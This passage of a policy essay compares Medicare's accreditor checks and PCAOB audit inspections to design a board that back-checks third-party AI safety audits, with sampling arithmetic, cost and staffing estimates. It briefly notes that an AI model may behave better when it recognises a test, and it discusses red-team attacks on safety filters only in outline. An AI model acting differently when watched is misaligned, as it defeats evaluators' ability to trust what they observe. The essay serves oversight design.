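CMS suspended the repeat surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and has since replaced them with direct observation. A CMS memo set out plans to restart validation using national contractors. Under the new method, government inspectors accompany the accreditor's team and score its performance instead of surveying the hospital again.

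The AHA, the hospitals' trade association, reports that a rule issued in June 2026 phases out the repeat surveys to reduce the burden on hospitals. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives the effective date as 16 June 2027. An accreditor that scores badly under observation will have to submit a correction plan, which CMS will publish. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that the accreditor will have ten business days to submit the plan.

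Direct observation has several advantages. Both teams see the hospital on the same day, so changing conditions cannot explain a disagreement. Inspectors can also see why a surveyor missed something, for instance because the surveyor did not open a door or talk to a nurse. And the rule is cheap. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) reports CMS's estimate that it costs about $2.6 million a year.

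But surveyors are likely to be more careful when an official is watching, just as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Some accreditors have also made supposedly unannounced visits easy to predict, according to Fierce Healthcare, by coming in the same week or month of every cycle or contacting the hospital about a payment shortly beforehand. An observer might not notice that the hospital had been expecting the visit. A surprise second survey a month later would be more likely to find the hospital unprepared.

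CMS could have kept a small number of repeat surveys to check whether accreditors perform as well when no one is observing them. A government designing checks on AI auditors should use observation to teach the auditors and repeat tests to judge them.

### Inspecting the financial auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It is a non-profit corporation that writes standards for the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget and standards.

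The PCAOB gets most of its money from outside the audit firms. Canadian Accountant reports that public companies and broker-dealers pay it a support fee, which recently fell by 18.4% to $306 million. A pooled levy on AI developers would work similarly.

Inspectors review the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. They read the files of selected audits to see whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* notes that inspectors select audits largely by risk and add some at random. Audits without enough evidence go into the part of the inspection report that people usually cite for the firm's deficiency rate.

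Combined rates for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) have moved a good deal:

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected in 2025 (PCAOB, 2026) and in eight of 64 at KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). The rates were much higher at the next two firms by size, at 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Across firms of all sizes, the rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. A deficiency means that the auditor had not done enough work to vouch for the company's accounts, which may still have been correct.

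These inspections are cheaper than repeating an audit, but they can miss an error that the auditor documented well. Medicare's old method was better in this respect, because state inspectors looked at the hospital itself.

Because inspectors choose risky audits, the published rates also do not describe a firm's average audit, and a change in how inspectors select audits can alter the rate from one year to the next. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. It also regards the recent fall in the rate as a sign of meaningful progress.

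### Can the 2025 figures be trusted?

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in one year. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the recent trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%, but it fell to 8%. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5%. Kramer puts the odds of the overall fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, although that figure is less meaningful for audits that inspectors did not choose at random.

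Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings the staff had proposed, though he admits this is speculative. Firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final one before publication. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The law keeps the whole process secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors got better or the inspections became more lenient.

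His suspicion stems partly from what has happened to the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, and *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut for 2027.

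Enforcement has weakened as well. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its financial penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In June, its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). The board has also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it planned to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

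Some of these changes may be sensible ways to save money, and the inspectors still find many faults elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025. But the support fee did not protect the PCAOB from politics, because the SEC controls both its budget and its board.

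An older scandal exposed a different weakness, which is that a back-check reveals little if the examiner knows in advance which cases will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect from current and former PCAOB employees. KPMG staff then reworked some of those files to improve them. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in its internal exams.

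### A similar board for AI auditors

Several proposals would give AI auditing an oversight body like the PCAOB. Raji, Xu and colleagues discussed an oversight board for AI auditors in 2022. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors". Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could play part of this role.

A board of this kind would have to write audit standards before it could inspect audits. PCAOB inspectors can fault an auditor for gathering too little evidence because a standard describes how much is enough. If an AI auditor attacks a filter 200 times and declares it safe, nobody can currently point to an agreed rule requiring 2,000 attempts.

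The first standards could be fairly simple. They should state how many trials each type of claim requires, how the auditor should mark borderline answers, and when it must refuse to give an opinion. They should also require the auditor to keep the records a second team would need to repeat each test.

### A back-check from start to finish

If an auditor signs a favourable report on a developer's model on 1 June, the developer has to keep an exact copy of what the auditor tested, including the filters and settings, for 90 days. A second team can then test the same system. Medicare could not ensure this for hospitals, because a hospital can change between the first inspection and the second.

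On 2 June the board decides which reports to check. It draws some at random and adds others that look risky, for example because the auditor is new or the model is unusually capable. It publishes the two groups' results separately, so that a change in how it chooses risky cases does not distort the trend. The auditor has already signed and deposited its records, so it cannot improve them.

The repeat testers then need secure access. They could work on the preserved copy in a room at the developer's offices, or on government computers for the most sensitive tests. The developer should not see the test requests, for the same reason that it should not see an auditor's hidden tests. The board should keep a log of everyone who knows which reports it has selected.

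A public body such as CAISI should run the tests that involve dangerous weapons, while a second auditor could do the others. The second auditor may be inclined to find fault because it competes with the first, or to overlook fault because it could be examined next. The board should therefore choose the second auditor at random and sometimes check its work too.

The testers should not see the first auditor's results until they have recorded their own. They rerun some of the original tests, try new ones, and then spend a few days attacking the model in any way they like. Without this last step, they would repeat the first auditor's choices and miss any danger it had overlooked.

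The board should decide in advance what counts as a disagreement. Suppose the auditor reported that 3 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, and the back-check finds that 15 of 1,000 similar attacks succeed. If the true rate were the same in both tests, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The board would then look for the cause. The auditor might have used unskilled attackers or marked harmful answers as harmless.

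Medicare's experience suggests publishing more than a single rate. For each auditor, the board should publish the number of reports it checked, how many contained a serious weakness, how many weaknesses the auditor found and how many it missed. These counts would distinguish an auditor that found nine out of ten weaknesses from one that found none. Auditors should be able to challenge a draft, but the board should publish how many findings it removed and why. That would settle the question Kramer cannot answer about the PCAOB.

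An auditor that missed something serious should face a proportionate penalty and more checks the following year. The PCAOB also threatens firms with publicity. It initially keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret, but publishes them if the firm does not address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, as it did with two reports in September (PCAOB, 2026). An AI auditor should get less time, perhaps 60 days, because its clients may release new models within a year.

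As in Medicare, the examined organisation should face a consequence as well. If the back-check finds a serious weakness in the model, the developer should have to fix it under the public body's supervision, whether or not the auditor was careless.

### Too few approvals to learn from

Let *q* be the share of an auditor's approvals that are wrong, and *d* the probability that a back-check detects the error when there is one. Each check of a randomly chosen approval then finds an error with probability *qd*. The chance that it finds nothing is 1 − *qd*, and the chance that *k* independent checks all find nothing is (1 − *qd*)^*k*. The probability of finding at least one wrong approval is therefore

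1 − (1 − *qd*)^*k*.

If a back-check detects 80% of errors, the results are:

| Approvals checked | 5% of approvals are wrong | 10% are wrong | 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 12% | 22% | 41% |
| 6 | 22% | 39% | 65% |
| 12 | 39% | 63% | 88% |
| 36 | 77% | 95% | over 99% |

Six developers, each with a report every six months, would produce at most 12 approvals a year. Suppose 8% of approvals are wrong and the board checks three a year. It would have a 22% chance of finding a wrong one, so in most years it would find none and might conclude that all was well. A 95% chance would require 36 checks, which would take 12 years at three a year, or three years if the board checked every report. By comparison, Medicare repeated 99 hospital surveys in 2019.

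These figures cover all the auditors together. If the board checked one report per year from each of three auditors, and 10% of each auditor's approvals were wrong, it would have only about a one in three chance of catching any particular auditor within five years.

The board would also learn little from a single discovery about how common errors are. If it checked three approvals and found one wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of wrong approvals would run from 1% to 91%. The board would have good reason to investigate that case, but not to rank the auditors.

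The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but they may not be. If an auditor uses the same faulty test for all its clients, its approvals may all be wrong together. Checking a second approval from that auditor would then add little, so the board should spread its checks across auditors. The board and the auditor may also miss the same kinds of weakness, in which case *d* is lower than it seems. The board could estimate *d* by planting known weaknesses in a test system and counting how many its own testers find. If they find 16 of 20, its best estimate is 80%, though a sample that small makes the estimate imprecise.

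### Checking claims inside each audit

The board could learn much more by checking individual claims in every audit than by repeating a few audits in full. An audit report may contain hundreds of separately testable claims, for example that a filter blocked 985 of 1,000 requests or that only 12 employees can copy the model.

Suppose each report contains 200 such claims, 3% of them are wrong, and a back-check detects 80% of the wrong ones. Checking a randomly chosen claim then has a 2.4% chance of revealing an error. If the board checks 30 claims in one report, it has a 52% chance of finding at least one error. If it does this for all 12 reports in a year, it checks 360 claims and can expect to find about nine errors.

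Nine errors are enough to start comparing auditors. Suppose 6% of one auditor's claims are wrong, compared with 1.5% for each of the other two. If the board checks 120 claims from each, it would find about six errors by the first and one or two by each of the others. A difference in one year might be due to chance, but the pattern would become clear in two or three years.

Errors that could reverse the verdict, such as a wrong success rate for weapons requests, matter more than trivial ones, such as a wrong date in a training record. If 20 of the 200 claims determine whether the model passes, the board should check as many of those as it can and draw a smaller random sample from the rest. Several wrong claims may also come from a single mistake, such as a faulty marking program, so the board should count the underlying mistakes as well as the wrong claims.

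The independent engineers in the Gujarat experiment also repeated a sample of individual readings instead of whole audits. Some claims about an AI developer cannot be checked this way. For example, two people may reasonably disagree about whether managers take safety seriously. The board should apply the arithmetic only to claims with a definite answer and have experienced auditors review the others.

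Sampling can also test only the claims that appear in a report, so an auditor could reduce its error rate by leaving out anything difficult. The standards should list the subjects that every report must cover, and the board should still repeat one or two whole audits a year to look for omissions.

### Cost, secrecy and staff

Checking a sample of claims from every report need not cost more than repeating a few audits in full. If a developer pays an auditor $4 million a year for two reports, each costs $2 million, and repeating three in full would cost about $6 million. Checking 30 of the 200 claims in a report might take a quarter of the original effort, since the testers would first have to get access and learn how the system works. At that rate, checking all 12 reports would also cost about $6 million.

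This would raise the six developers' audit bills by a quarter. The extra cost would still be less than 2% of the PCAOB's 2027 budget, and small compared with what the developers spend on building models. The levy that pays the auditors could cover it. Congress should set the minimum number of checks in law, because otherwise an administration that disliked the results could stop the checks by not ordering any.

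The board can't publish everything it finds, because a detailed account of how testers got past a filter would help other people do the same. It could publish the number and severity of misses immediately and release the technical details after the developer has fixed the weakness. Some details about biological weapons may never be safe to publish. Members of Congress with security clearance, or an inspector general, could read the full version to check that the board was not hiding its own mistakes.

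The risk of leaks is another reason to prefer checks of selected claims, since most testers would need access to only part of the system.

Staff may be harder to find than money. If an auditor needs 40 people to write six reports a year, each report takes nearly seven years of staff time. Spending a quarter of that effort on each of 12 reports would take about 20 full-time testers. That is more than three times the six analysts who reviewed every college accreditor, and the testers would need much rarer skills. The auditors would already employ many of the people with those skills.

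The board could borrow specialists from auditors unconnected with the case, and from universities or national laboratories. Computers can rerun many of the recorded tests with little supervision, as long as the board does not grade the answers with the same model the auditor used. The board's own experts could then concentrate on attacking safeguards and investigating disagreements. If the board could hire only ten people in its first year, it should check the decisive claims in all 12 reports before repeating any audit in full.
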